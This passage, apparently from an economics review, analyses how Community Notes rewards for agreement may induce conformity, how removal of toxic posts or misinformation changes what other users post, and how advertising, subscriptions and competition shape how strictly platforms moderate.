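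*a* = ρ*r\** + (1 − ρ)*m*.

Take a note with a true helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.3, and keep μ at 0.2. Leaving out random error, a contributor at +1 privately scores it 1.0 and a contributor at −1 scores it 0.4. If both are honest, the midpoint between the camps is 0.7. Subtracting μ gives 0.5, so X displays the note. Now let everyone expect a verdict of 0.3 and give it half the weight. The reports become 0.65 and 0.35, the midpoint is 0.5, and the estimated helpfulness falls to 0.3. X withholds the note. The gap between the camps has also halved, so the note looks less divisive than it is. (These figures ignore the penalties and assume that the algorithm already knows μ and the raters' viewpoints from other notes.)

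If contributors report honestly, random error shrinks as ratings accumulate. If one person's error is typically 0.4, the error in the average of 100 people's ratings is typically 0.04, and for 10,000 people it is 0.004. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that with honest reports the platform's estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the numbers of users and notes grow. The error from conformity doesn't shrink, because contributors share the same forecast. In the example it equals (1 − ρ)(*m* − μ − *i*), or 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.2, however many people rate the note. The general theorem establishes only that the estimate will converge to the wrong value for at least one note, and doesn't give the size of the error.

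The proof for honest reports also assumes that each person rates a random set of notes, whereas contributors actually tend to rate posts from the other side. It further assumes that the platform knows the average viewpoint of its users. The platform can't infer this from ratings, because shifting everyone's viewpoint by the same amount and adjusting each note's helpfulness to compensate would leave every prediction unchanged.

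The model also predicts that conformity pulls raters' estimated viewpoints towards the majority. If the algorithm's estimate is 80 per cent of a user's true viewpoint plus 0.1 in the majority's direction, a minority user at −0.5 appears at −0.3. Another at −0.1 appears at +0.02 and counts as part of the majority, so the minority looks smaller than it is.

### Where the forecast comes from

Each contributor in this model makes a best response to a forecast, which is an input to the model. Alimohammadi and colleagues place no restrictions on it, so it could be an average of earlier ratings or a sophisticated guess about the algorithm. In a full equilibrium, the forecast would also have to match the verdict that everyone's reports produce.

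That requirement could remove the bias. In the example, contributors expected 0.3 but their reports had a midpoint of 0.5. If they expected 0.5 for the next such note, the midpoint would be 0.6, and if they then expected 0.6, it would be 0.65. Their forecasts would approach 0.7, where the estimated helpfulness is 0.5 again and X displays the note. Some bias remains if contributors predict the average rating instead of the midpoint. When 60 per cent of raters are on the plus side, the forecast settles at 0.76 and the estimate at 0.53, a small error in the majority's favour.

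Rating Impact, however, depends on a yes-or-no result, so contributors may forecast either 1 (Helpful) or 0 (Not Helpful). If they give their own judgement a weight of only 0.1, the note's estimated helpfulness is 0.77 when they all expect it to succeed and −0.13 when they all expect it to fail, which is below the −0.05 cutoff for "Not Helpful". Both expectations come true, so the note's fate depends only on what contributors expect. Agreement is a strategic complement here. The equilibrium in which the note fails exists only if contributors give their own judgement a weight below about 0.21, and nobody seems to have measured that weight.

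Research on rewarding opinions that nobody can verify suggests that rewards for agreement would discourage honesty most on politically divisive notes. According to *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), such rewards typically make honesty an equilibrium only under the strong condition that each person, whatever their opinion, thinks others are more likely to report that opinion than any other. A contributor can easily believe this about a note correcting a football score, but someone in a political minority often can't believe it about a note on abortion. The paper proposes rewarding people for agreeing on which of two items is better, and proves that honesty is then the best strategy in several standard models of ranking. The problem would presumably return if two camps ranked notes in opposite orders.

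### Ratings before and after October 2022

X publishes its rating data and much of its code, but not the viewpoint scores. Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm themselves for each week from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters on the minority side** | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| **Correlation between viewpoint alignment and rating (1,202 continuing raters)** | 0.79 | 0.53 |
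| **Success rate of notes, controversial topics** | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| **Success rate of notes, uncontroversial topics** | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| **Squared error in predicting the next week's ratings** | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The minority shrank, as the model predicts, and those who remained in it also moved towards the centre. The second row shows how well *fᵤgₙ*, the match between a rater's viewpoint and a note's, predicted the rating. The fall in this correlation means that continuing raters followed their own side less closely, which fits conformity. But it would also fit what Twitter hoped for, that people would put politics aside and rate notes on their merits. We can't tell from the correlation whether a contributor has become fairer or is hiding an opinion.

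Notes succeeded more often on both kinds of topic, but the increase was larger for uncontroversial ones. The researchers estimate, using difference-in-differences over 12 weeks on either side of the cutoff, that the gap grew by 8.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). Minority raters also moved away from controversial notes. The share of their ratings that went to these notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change for other raters. Raters in the model can't choose which notes to rate, so the model doesn't predict this shift, but the reward could explain it because uncontroversial notes are a safer way to earn points.

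The rise in prediction error is harder to reconcile with the model. If a rater gives equal weight to a judgement and a forecast, and the two have independent errors of the same size, the resulting report has half the random variance of an honest one. Conformity should then make ratings easier to predict. It would make them harder to predict only if the forecast errors had over three times the variance of the judgement errors. An influx of new raters with short histories seems a more likely cause.

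### What else changed that autumn

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **7 September 2022** | Twitter announces the rule for new contributors and says half of US users will see helpful notes |
| **1 October** | Cutoff used in the study |
| **6 October** | Twitter announces that all US users will see notes |
| **11 December** | People outside the United States can see and rate notes |
| **21 December** | The rule starts to apply to existing contributors |
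| **1 January 2023** | Data on the 1,202 continuing raters end |

Digital Trends reports the first expansion, Nieman Lab (2022) the second and Social Media Today the third. The researchers also found that how sharply raters divided into two camps changed abruptly at the cutoff. But the cutoff comes more than three weeks after Twitter announced the rule and only five days before notes became visible nationwide, so the timing doesn't show that the rule caused the change.

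A more serious problem is that the September requirement covered only new contributors, according to the December announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. Most of the 1,202 continuing raters therefore didn't have to earn the right to write notes until 11 days before their data end. Some may have expected the change, and the 66 per cent filter gave all of them a reason to agree, but that reason doesn't seem to have been new.

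The same problem affects a comparison between old and new contributors. Between October and January, old contributors moved towards the majority by about 0.05 more than new ones did, which Alimohammadi and colleagues take as a sign that the policy change made old contributors more strategic. But for most of that time, the new contributors were the ones who had to earn points. They may have conformed from their first rating and so shown no shift, but the comparison can't establish that.

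New entrants complicate the results in another way. *Twitter is making its crowdsourced fact-checks visible to all U.S. users* reports that the pilot had around 15,000 contributors and that Twitter planned to add about 1,000 a week. In the study, roughly half of the new raters were on the minority side, compared with less than a third of the old ones, so their arrival should have raised the minority's share. But viewpoint scores are relative, and the algorithm recalculates them as ratings arrive, so an influx of different people can change an old contributor's score even if that person rates exactly as before. The measured change also depends on the version of the code. From October to January, the minority share among old contributors fell by 6.6 percentage points with the 2022 code and by 3.0 with part of the 2025 code.

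Twitter also loosened its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. Comparing controversial and uncontroversial topics removes this effect only if the change helped both equally, and it probably didn't. Lowering the threshold admits notes that scored just below it, and controversial notes tend to score further below because the algorithm attributes much of their support to politics. If the new definition admitted an extra 14 in every 100 uncontroversial notes and 6 in every 100 controversial ones, the gap would grow by 8 percentage points even if nobody changed how they rated.

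A test using the five-point threshold could avoid most of these problems. A new contributor with a score of four has a strong reason to match the outcome, and much less reason once the score reaches five. If the reward causes conformity, a contributor's ratings should follow their own viewpoint more closely soon after they reach five. Researchers could look for this change in the public data at any date, without relying on the autumn of 2022.

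### Giving more weight to predictable raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree. The platform first fits the usual equation and records the gap between each rating and the equation's prediction. It then refits the equation, weighting each rater by 1 divided by their average squared gap. A rater with a typical gap of 0.2 gets a weight of 25, and one with a typical gap of 0.5 gets a weight of 4. Someone who consistently dislikes the other side's notes keeps their influence, because the viewpoint term already predicts the dislike.

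The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024. It cut the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7 per cent and the median error by 28.0 per cent. This difference suggests that the method improved predictions that were already fairly close but did little for the worst ones. The researchers didn't test whether the method would choose more accurate notes.

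They prove that, if contributors are honest, their method gives the most precise estimates of any method that weights raters in this way. They leave its effect on incentives as a separate question. The method removes the penalty for consistent disagreement, but it still rewards conformity, because a contributor who always reported the expected consensus would be very predictable and would gain weight. It would also undervalue an expert who was the only person to notice the flaw in a popular note.

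### Raters who want to do harm

Platforms reward agreement partly to protect themselves from sabotage. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested that protection by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note was. Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm withheld many helpful notes, and a larger share of the notes it published was unhelpful when the notes were politically polarised.

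The researchers then added a small minority of raters who deliberately marked down good notes. The agreement filter caught these raters when there were few, but it stopped working once there were enough to shift the consensus, because it compares raters with that consensus. The simulated saboteurs follow fixed rules, and the honest raters never adapt to them. The results therefore show how much damage an attack could do, but not whether anyone would find one worthwhile.

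### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal keeps X's estimates of the raters but changes how the platform decides whether to publish a note. X publishes only about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, partly because of the imaginary ratings. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main scorer's other conditions, about a third would qualify if they received more ratings of the same quality.

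The imaginary ratings can also cause a helpful rating to lower a note's score. A note with 20 ratings that average 0.58 after subtracting the other terms scores just over 0.400. If a very lenient user then rates it as helpful, that rating may count as only 0.3 after subtracting the user's leniency. The score then drops to 0.397, and the note no longer qualifies.

Under Laprevotte's rule, a platform would compare the evidence for a new note with that for notes it has already published. The comparison uses eight measures, four for each political camp: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters. To be published, a new note must do at least as well on all eight measures as five published notes did, and no rejected note can have done at least as well as the new one. The new note also needs a minimum level of support and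 has to pass again after one more strongly negative rating.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, compared with the 91,670 that X published, and 69,074 notes were in both groups. It would have published these shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. They rated as helpful 85.8 per cent of the notes that only the new rule would have published, 86.5 per cent of those that only X published, and 92.0 per cent of the shared notes.

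If X used the rule alongside its current one, notes would be harder to sabotage but easier to promote. One established account could suppress 5.6 per cent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 per cent, but five accounts could get 17.7 per cent of their targets published, up from 4.0 per cent. The replay takes the ratings as given, and Laprevotte says it can't show how earlier publication would change them. The precedents come from a system that rewards agreement, so any conformity bias in the old decisions would carry over to the new ones.

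### How the system has changed since 2023

The evidence on conformity comes from a much smaller programme than today's, which has about 1.5 million raters and 3 million notes. Meta has adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. To be displayed on X, a note now needs a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 and a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings, as well as a helpfulness score of 0.40. X waits briefly before displaying the note and fixes its status after two weeks. In November 2025, X added a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

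Community Notes has changed since the reward for agreement was introduced in September 2022. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that X added a rating in 2023 for notes that aren't needed, such as those attached to opinions. AI systems have written notes since July 2025, and enrolled developers can submit them automatically, but human contributors still rate them. If AI comes to write most notes, people may care less about earning the right to write them, and the reward would have less influence on their ratings.

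A smaller group may be setting the consensus that newcomers have to match. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) analysed ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that activity had become concentrated in a shrinking core of very active contributors, each focused on a limited set of authors. Newcomers who want to earn points quickly would then have an incentive to learn what that core likes.

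## How removal rules change what other users post

Most users never have a post removed, but a removal rule can still change what they write, because it changes how many people see their posts and how readers respond. The effect may depend on what the rule targets. Toxic posts are rude, hateful or threatening, whether or not they are true, and readers can usually recognise them. Misinformation can be polite, and readers often can't tell that it is false. Economists have modelled the side effects of removing each kind of post.

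### Civil users in a divided audience

*Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform that removes only toxic posts. Each user belongs to one of two political groups, A or B, and is either toxic or civil by temperament. All users read, and each decides whether to write one post.

Readers dislike toxicity, and they also dislike posts from the other side. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on politics, and 1 − α is the weight they put on toxicity. A high α represents affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other side as a group, whatever its members actually say. Readers' tastes also vary at random. A civil post then has these chances of a positive or negative reaction, including comments:

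| | Positive reaction | Negative reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader on the same side** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Reader on the other side** | (1 − α)/2 | (1 + 2α)/4 |

A civil user's payoff from posting is

reach × (chance of a positive reaction + ω × chance of a negative one) + private motive,

where ω lies between −1 and 0 and measures how much criticism hurts. Reach is 1 minus the total volume of posts that survive moderation, so each post gets more readers when there are fewer of them. The private motive is a random number between −1 and 1. Users post if the payoff is positive, and in equilibrium they correctly expect how much everyone else will post.

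In this model, removing toxic posts affects civil users only by increasing their reach. More readers are welcome if the average reader's reaction is pleasant, and unwelcome if it isn't. When ω = −1, so that criticism hurts as much as praise pleases, the average reaction to a civil post is worth

1/4 − α × (share of readers on the other side).

In the neutral benchmark, α is zero and the average reaction is worth 1/4 to everyone, so removal leads civil users in both groups to post more. If the groups are equal in size and α is above 1/2, the average reaction is negative for everyone, and civil users in both groups post less under removal.

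The groups can respond differently when one is larger. Suppose 70 per cent of users belong to group A and α is 0.5. The average reaction is worth 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 to a civil user in A and 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10 to one in B. The rule applies equally to both groups and gives them the same extra reach, but it encourages A and discourages B. With these group sizes, this happens whenever α is between about 0.36 and 0.83.

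The table gives the percentage of civil users who post in equilibrium, assuming that a fifth of all users are toxic and that half of them belong to each group.

| Weight on politics (α) | A, no removal | A, full removal | B, no removal | B, full removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 56.1% | 56.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% |
| **0.5** | 52.6% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 47.1% |
| **0.9** | 49.5% | 49.4% | 39.7% | 38.1% |

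Bao and Liu named the paper after Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 theory that people who think they are in a minority fall silent, which makes their view seem even rarer. They also prove that removal widens the welfare gap between the two groups' readers. Everyone sees less toxicity, but readers in B see a feed that leans further towards A. A fall in one side's posts after a new rule therefore does not prove that the moderators were biased.

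The effects in the example are small, though. At α = 0.5, the gap between the groups is about 5 percentage points without any moderation, and removing every toxic post raises it to about 6. The exact sizes mean little because they depend on the range chosen for private motives, but most of the minority's silence in this example comes from polarisation rather than from moderation.

### What the result depends on

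Bao and Liu assume that no more than two-thirds of users are toxic, because in their model removal can encourage toxic users to post. These users mostly attract criticism, and the platform doesn't punish them for a removed post, so removal spares them the criticism. In the example with α = 0.5, the proportion of toxic users who try to post rises from 37 per cent with no removal to 50 per cent with full removal. Normally the platform still removes enough to reduce the toxic content that readers see. But if α were 0, ω were −1 and more than three-quarters of users were toxic, a little removal would increase that content. The cap rules this out, and the share of toxic users on real platforms is presumably far below it.

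The assumption that users dislike criticism matters more. With a 70:30 split, removal can discourage the minority only if a negative reaction hurts at least a quarter as much as a positive one pleases. Bao and Liu cite a survey in which about 22 per cent of creators said they censored themselves to avoid negative reactions, so some aversion to criticism is realistic.

The platform in the model also removes toxic posts but not toxic replies. Bao and Liu argue that real moderation tools act mainly on posts, and that removing replies too would not change the basic mechanism, but it could change the result. In the example with α = 0.5, removal would encourage the minority if it also made the average negative reaction hurt about a quarter less.

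The model is also biased in the same direction because it omits fear: toxic posts crowd out civil ones but don't frighten anyone. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of activists on Instagram, points to evidence that exposure to hate speech deters people from joining public debate or revealing parts of their identity. If minorities receive more of the abuse, removing it could encourage them to post, even if removal also brings them more hostile readers.

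Bao and Liu relax their assumption that every post reaches both sides equally. In the example, if the feed hid a minority user's posts from more than about 57 per cent of the other side, removal would encourage the minority too. But a personalised feed also shields toxic users from their critics, so under weak moderation it lets more of the minority's toxic content through. Adding politically neutral users doesn't reliably help either. When partisans care only about politics and users dislike criticism as much as they like praise, removal also discourages the neutral users unless they make up at least half of the platform's users.

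### Easier persuasion and less effort

For misinformation, the closest counterpart is Ng and Taylor's game, the first example of a model given earlier. In that game, an honest sender with a good product gains *v* from a sale and puts in effort *v*(1 − *I*), which falls as the inspection rate *I* rises. But more inspection also attracts more senders to the platform, so the best rate balances these two effects.

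A sender must decide whether to join, at a cost *c*, before learning whether the product is good, which it is with probability *p*. If the product is good, the sender gets what remains of *v* after the effort, which is *vI*. The expected return from joining is therefore *pvI*, and the sender joins if *I* is above *c*/(*pv*).

Suppose *v* is 10 and *p* is 0.4, so the return from joining is 4*I*. A user gains 12 from buying a good product, plus 2 for each unit of effort *e* the sender puts into the post, because a clear and entertaining post has value in itself. Each unit of effort lowers the sender's payoff by 1. An honest post about a good product is then worth 10 − *e* to the sender and 12 + 2*e* to the user, or 22 + *e* in total. A bad product adds nothing, because the sender admits it is bad and the user would not have bought it anyway. Each sender who joins therefore adds 0.4(22 + *e*)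 − *c* on average.

The table compares two populations of 100 senders, in which joining costs some senders 0.4 and the rest 2. Senders who would just break even are assumed to join, and inspection is free.

| Inspection rate | Effort | 90 senders with low costs: number joining | Total gain | 10 senders with low costs: number joining | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 9 | 90 | 1,080 | 10 | 120 |
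| **50%** | 5 | 100 | 1,024 | 100 | 896 |
| **100%** | 0 | 100 | 824 | 100 | 696 |

In the first population, inspecting 10 per cent of posts is best, even though inspecting them all would be free. Raising the rate to 50 per cent attracts the last ten senders, but everyone's effort drops from 9 to 5. In the second population, most senders join only at the higher rate, so 50 per cent is best.

This result holds only if users gain more from effort than senders lose by making it. If users gained only 0.5 from each unit, effort would be mostly a wasteful way of proving honesty, and full inspection would be best. A low optimal inspection rate does not justify whatever rate a platform chooses, because, as Ng and Taylor add in their June 2026 revision, platforms often have an incentive to allow too much false content.

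Mistakes by the moderator also deter honest senders. If each inspection leads to the wrong decision with probability μ, a sender joins only if (1 − 2μ)*I* is above *c*/(*pv*). In the example, a moderator who is wrong at least a quarter of the time can't attract the senders with a cost of 2, however many posts it inspects.

### Which conclusions carry over

Removing toxic posts probably doesn't cause the same fall in effort. Senders in Ng and Taylor's game put in effort because readers can't see whether a claim is true. But readers can see whether a post is abusive, so a civil user doesn't need to prove their civility with a better script or clearer graphics. Honest or civil users may put in less effort for other reasons, but not because the removal of toxic posts has made them easier to believe.

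Mistaken removals should discourage any user who expects to lose acceptable posts from writing them. Bao and Liu leave out this effect by assuming that the platform never removes a civil post.

The mechanism described for toxicity should partly apply to misinformation. Removing false posts also frees up attention, and an honest user in a political minority may gain mainly hostile readers. But users may also trust the remaining posts more, as in the labelling experiments, which would make the extra readers friendlier. The net effect on honest minority users is therefore harder to predict for misinformation than for toxicity.

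### What people write when they see less toxicity

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues studied 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from some of them. Over six weeks, the extension hid about 7 per cent of what the treated users would have seen. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter, relative to the mean.

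Treated users' engagement, measured by an index that includes posting, fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and their time on Facebook fell by 9 per cent. They also posted fewer tweets from their phones, where the extension did not work, so they had not simply switched devices.

Two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, found no such change. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report on 100,000 users in each trial. The first trial tested a filter that acted only after someone had reported a comment, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12 per cent. The second tested a filter that scored posts and comments as soon as users wrote them, and it cut views of offensive posts by 95 per cent. Neither filter significantly changed how much people posted or commented, or how much offensive content they wrote.

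The amount of toxicity in the feed could explain why the Nextdoor and browser experiments had different results. Before the second Nextdoor trial, offensive posts made up only about 0.06 per cent of post views. Even a near-perfect filter therefore left the average feed almost unchanged, whereas the browser extension removed one item in fifteen.

The Nextdoor results are also less precise than the number of users suggests, because most people rarely post. The published averages and test statistics for the second trial imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in posts from roughly a 7 per cent fall to a 25 per cent rise. Offensive writing was even rarer, at about 100 comments per group in each 60-day period, so a 25 per cent fall in it would probably have gone undetected.

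*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a third, more drastic experiment, which gave some of 8 million users of a TikTok-like Indian platform a random feed instead of a ranked one. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 per cent and their overall use of the platform by 35 per cent. These users shared fewer toxic posts, largely because they saw fewer posts of any kind, but they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. The random feed changed much more than toxicity, so the experiment is weak evidence about removal.

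Like the earlier feed experiments, these changed what individual users read but not how many people read their posts, so none of them tests Bao and Liu's mechanism. On Nextdoor, for example, treated and untreated neighbours post to the same audience. If the filter gave civil posts more readers, it did so for both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The increase would also have been tiny, because the filter freed so little attention.

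### When a platform punishes or protects others

A Twitter experiment by Jiménez Durán comes closer to measuring how removal affects the people it is meant to protect. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), reporting hateful posts did not change the posters' activity or their likelihood of posting hate again, but it made the people under attack more active. This supports the protective effect that Bao and Liu leave out. The experiment doesn't rule out their mechanism, because acting on a few hateful posts would hardly change the reach of other users' posts.

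Users may also respond to seeing the platform enforce its rules. The filters on Nextdoor and in the browser experiment worked without notifying anyone. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) cites research suggesting that public explanations of removals can improve the behaviour of bystanders who read them, because they learn what the community expects. A visible rule could therefore change what civil users post even where a hidden filter doesn't.

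When rules change across a whole platform, both the reach of posts and users' expectations can adjust. Bao and Liu cite a study in which hate speech nearly doubled after Twitter relaxed its rules in 2022. Grüning and Katsaros describe another in which the removal of President Trump's account was associated with less toxicity and less engagement among his followers. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, in *Moderating Without Censuring*, report that Germany's law against online hate speech reduced hate both online and offline without harming public debate. This is evidence against widespread silencing, but if civil users in a small political group posted less, a national average might not show it.

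In 2020 Reddit closed a large number of toxic communities at once, in what became known as the Great Ban. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, found that toxicity fell slightly overall among the users affected, but a significant minority became much more toxic. Bao and Liu note that most of the others, especially the less toxic ones, posted less or stopped. The loss of the communities where they used to post is a simpler explanation for this than silencing by a more hostile audience.

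Some banned users also move elsewhere. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that bans on fringe Reddit communities substantially increased activity and the number of newcomers in r/exredpill, a forum for people leaving one such movement. Quarantines, which restrict a community without closing it, had little effect. A researcher counting posts in the communities that stayed open might mistake this migration for increased posting by existing members.

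### Finding a silenced minority

Evidence that one side rarely posts in a community is not enough to confirm the model. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed 218 members of r/politics, a large Reddit forum, and found that the politics of the articles posted there did not match the members' own. Moderation may have contributed to the mismatch, but so may members' wish to be liked. Kanik and Hakobyan (2024), in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, show that even without moderation, an opinion can vanish from a platform because each person who holds it gains by posting something more popular.

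Bao and Liu's main prediction, that removing toxic posts makes civil members of a local minority post less, remains untested. To test it, a platform would have to introduce removal in whole communities chosen at random and compare them with communities without it. The communities would need to differ in political balance and have enough toxic posts for removal to free up noticeable attention. Researchers would then record how many people saw each civil post, how they reacted, and how often its author posted again.

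If the model is right, civil members of the minority in a polarised community should get more views and more hostile reactions, and then post less. People with the same politics should post more in communities where they are the majority. If protection from abuse matters more, they should post more whether they are in the majority or the minority. Removing abusive replies in half of the treated communities would test whether that is enough to reverse the minority's drop in posting.

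Testing Ng and Taylor's predictions requires different data. Ng and Taylor describe the existing evidence on whether moderation attracts creators as mixed, and none of the studies above measures how much effort goes into honest posts. A shopping site could randomly assign inspection rates to different kinds of product and announce the rates to reviewers. If the predictions are right, higher rates should attract more first-time reviewers, and honest reviews should become shorter or have fewer photographs. Researchers would have to track existing reviewers separately, because newcomers might put less effort into their reviews, lowering the average even if no existing reviewer tried less hard.

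## How strictly a platform chooses to moderate

In most of the models so far, the moderation rule is fixed and everyone else adjusts to it, but real platforms choose their own rules. How strict they are may depend on who pays them, how much advertisers dislike bad content, and where users could go instead. Economists model this choice by finding the rule that maximises the platform's profit. Most of these models are about extreme or "unsafe" content in general, of which misinformation is only one kind.

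### Revenue from advertising or subscriptions

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang model a platform whose users differ in how extreme their posts are. Extremeness, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the platform removes every post above a cutoff, *y*. Users gain α*x* from posting and *v* from reading, but they dislike posts more extreme than their own, and lose more the more extreme those posts are. If everyone up to the cutoff takes part, a user's total payoff is

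α*x* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2.

People leave if this is negative or if the platform removes their posts.

A platform funded by advertising earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. Suppose *v* is 0.32 and α is 0.2. Without moderation, the mildest 43 per cent of people stay away and the other 57 per cent join. If the platform then removes the most extreme 1 per cent, about 1.6 per cent join from the milder group that had stayed away. Tightening the rule keeps increasing the total number of users until the cutoff reaches 0.8. By then everyone below the cutoff has joined, so a stricter rule would only lose users.

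A subscription platform earns its fee times the number of subscribers. At a cutoff of 0.8, the mildest user gets no net benefit from the platform and would leave if charged anything. A stricter rule makes the remaining users willing to pay, so the platform accepts a smaller audience.

| Who sets the rule | Aim | Cutoff | Share of people who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertising platform** | most users | 0.80 | 80% |
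| **Social planner** | highest total payoff for users | 0.67 | 67% |
| **Subscription platform** | highest fee revenue | 0.46 | 46% |

The planner also counts the harm users do to one another. The advertising platform keeps the most extreme user allowed under a cutoff of 0.8, even though that user gains 0.48 from the platform and does milder users a total of 0.64 in harm.

If people care much more about posting than reading, neither advertising-funded nor subscription platforms moderate. As that preference grows, subscription platforms stop moderating first, because their fees have already driven away the mild users who would benefit most. The model therefore predicts that subscription platforms will moderate either very strictly or not at all. Liu and colleagues found that only two of 103 social media sites did not moderate, and both were funded by subscriptions. The other subscription sites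 tended to have stricter written rules than advertising-funded ones. However, two sites are weak evidence, and written rules are a poor measure of enforcement.

### Why a platform might not want better detection

Liu and colleagues then assume that the platform sometimes makes mistakes. It leaves up a post it meant to remove with some probability, and removes a post it meant to keep with the same probability. Each removal lowers the poster's payoff by *c*.

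With the values used for one of the paper's graphs (*v* = 0.25, α = 0.2, *c* = 0.3), an advertising platform with perfect detection attracts 71 per cent of people. If it misjudges one post in five, it can attract 84 per cent by setting a stricter cutoff of 0.61. Everyone below the cutoff stays, and so do the most extreme 23 per cent, who value posting so highly that they stay even though only a fifth of their posts survive. Perfect detection would drive this extreme group out, so the platform would turn down the better technology even if it were free.

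A platform that adopts better detection technology may relax its rule. Once detection is fairly accurate, fewer mistakes make mild users happier, so the platform can allow posts that are slightly more extreme without losing those users. The effect is tiny in this example, where cutting the error rate from 10 per cent to zero raises the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.71.

These results give some reason to be sceptical when an advertising-funded platform blames its lapses on technology. They depend on extreme users not minding removal much (a small *c*), because otherwise those users would leave anyway. A subscription platform always wants perfect detection, since it can charge users for the improvement. The argument also carries over poorly to misinformation. In the model, mild users join because they notice that the extreme posts have gone, but readers who can't recognise a false story won't notice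 when it is removed.

### Advertisers who avoid unsafe content

Madio and Quinn (2020), in *User-Generated Content, Strategic Moderation, and Advertising*, add advertisers who worry about what appears next to their ads. The platform's profit is

*ap* − *C*(*m*),

where *a* is the number of advertisers, *p* is the price each one pays, *m* is the strictness of moderation from 0 to 1, and *C* is its cost. Stricter moderation attracts advertisers by making the platform safer for their brands. But it also drives away users who like the unsafe content or resent being policed, and advertisers pay less for a smaller audience. The platform tightens its rule until the extra advertising revenue only just covers the extra cost. If the loss of audience matters more to advertisers than safety does, it doesn't moderate at all.

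Pressure from advertisers can lead a platform to moderate less if moderation is expensive. As advertisers grow more worried, the platform moderates more at first, but it eventually becomes cheaper to compensate them with lower prices, and moderation falls. When moderation is cheap, the platform keeps doing more of it as advertisers' worries grow.

Platforms have faced both sides of this trade-off in practice. Between 2017 and 2019, big brands suspended campaigns on YouTube after their ads appeared beside extremist videos, and some cut their spending there by up to 70 per cent. YouTube tightened its rules and closed 400 channels. Tumblr banned pornography in late 2018 to protect advertisers and lost nearly 30 per cent of its traffic. Madio and Quinn also mention that Tumblr's value fell from $1.1 billion to a sale price of $3 million, but much of that fall probably had other causes.

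When they model two platforms competing for users, they find that moderation falls as the platforms become closer substitutes. Each platform relaxes its rule to attract the other's users, but neither gains any because both do it. In their formula, if users' dislike of ads is 1/2 and the other parameters are 1, halving users' attachment to their preferred platform cuts moderation from 15 to 7 per cent of the maximum.

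This result depends largely on the competition model's assumption that no user dislikes unsafe content. Under the same formula, competition makes both platforms stricter if the average user dislikes such content more than a quarter as strongly as the average user in the example likes it. Liu and colleagues assume that users dislike extreme posts, so the two models differ on a point that researchers could measure.

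Madio and Quinn also examine a tax on digital advertising, which the economist Paul Romer proposed in 2019 as a way to curb misinformation. A tax of *f* on each ad changes the platform's profit to *a*(*p* − *f*) − *C*(*m*). Suppose stricter moderation would cost 20 and bring in 30 more advertisers at a price of 1. Without the tax, the platform gains 10. With a tax of 0.4 per ad and the same price, the new advertisers bring in only 18, so the platform would lose 2 by moderating more strictly. A percentage tax on revenue would have a similar effect, but a tax on profit would not if the platform could deduct its moderation spending, because the tax would then reduce the added revenue and the added cost in the same proportion.

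### When a popular platform can be strict

Sasaki and Langbort ask how strict a popular platform can be when a laxer one is available. The popular platform limits how often an outlet may lie, and its rival sets no limit. The outlet chooses a platform, and its readers then decide whether to follow. Readers value both the outlet's news and talking to their friends, who all start on the popular platform.

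With the paper's standard values, the facts suit the outlet 20 per cent of the time. The rest of the time it lies with probability β, so it persuades a trusting reader in 0.2 + 0.8β of cases. Suppose it has 100 readers. Its best choice on the lax platform is β = 0.25, which would bring 75 readers with it and persuade 0.4 × 75 = 30 of them. If it lied more, its news would be worth too little to make people leave their friends. If the popular platform banned lying completely, the outlet would persuade only 20 readers there, so it would move. The strictest rule that keeps it is β = 0.125, which also lets it persuade 30. If no more than 50 readers would follow the outlet, the popular platform could ban lying altogether.

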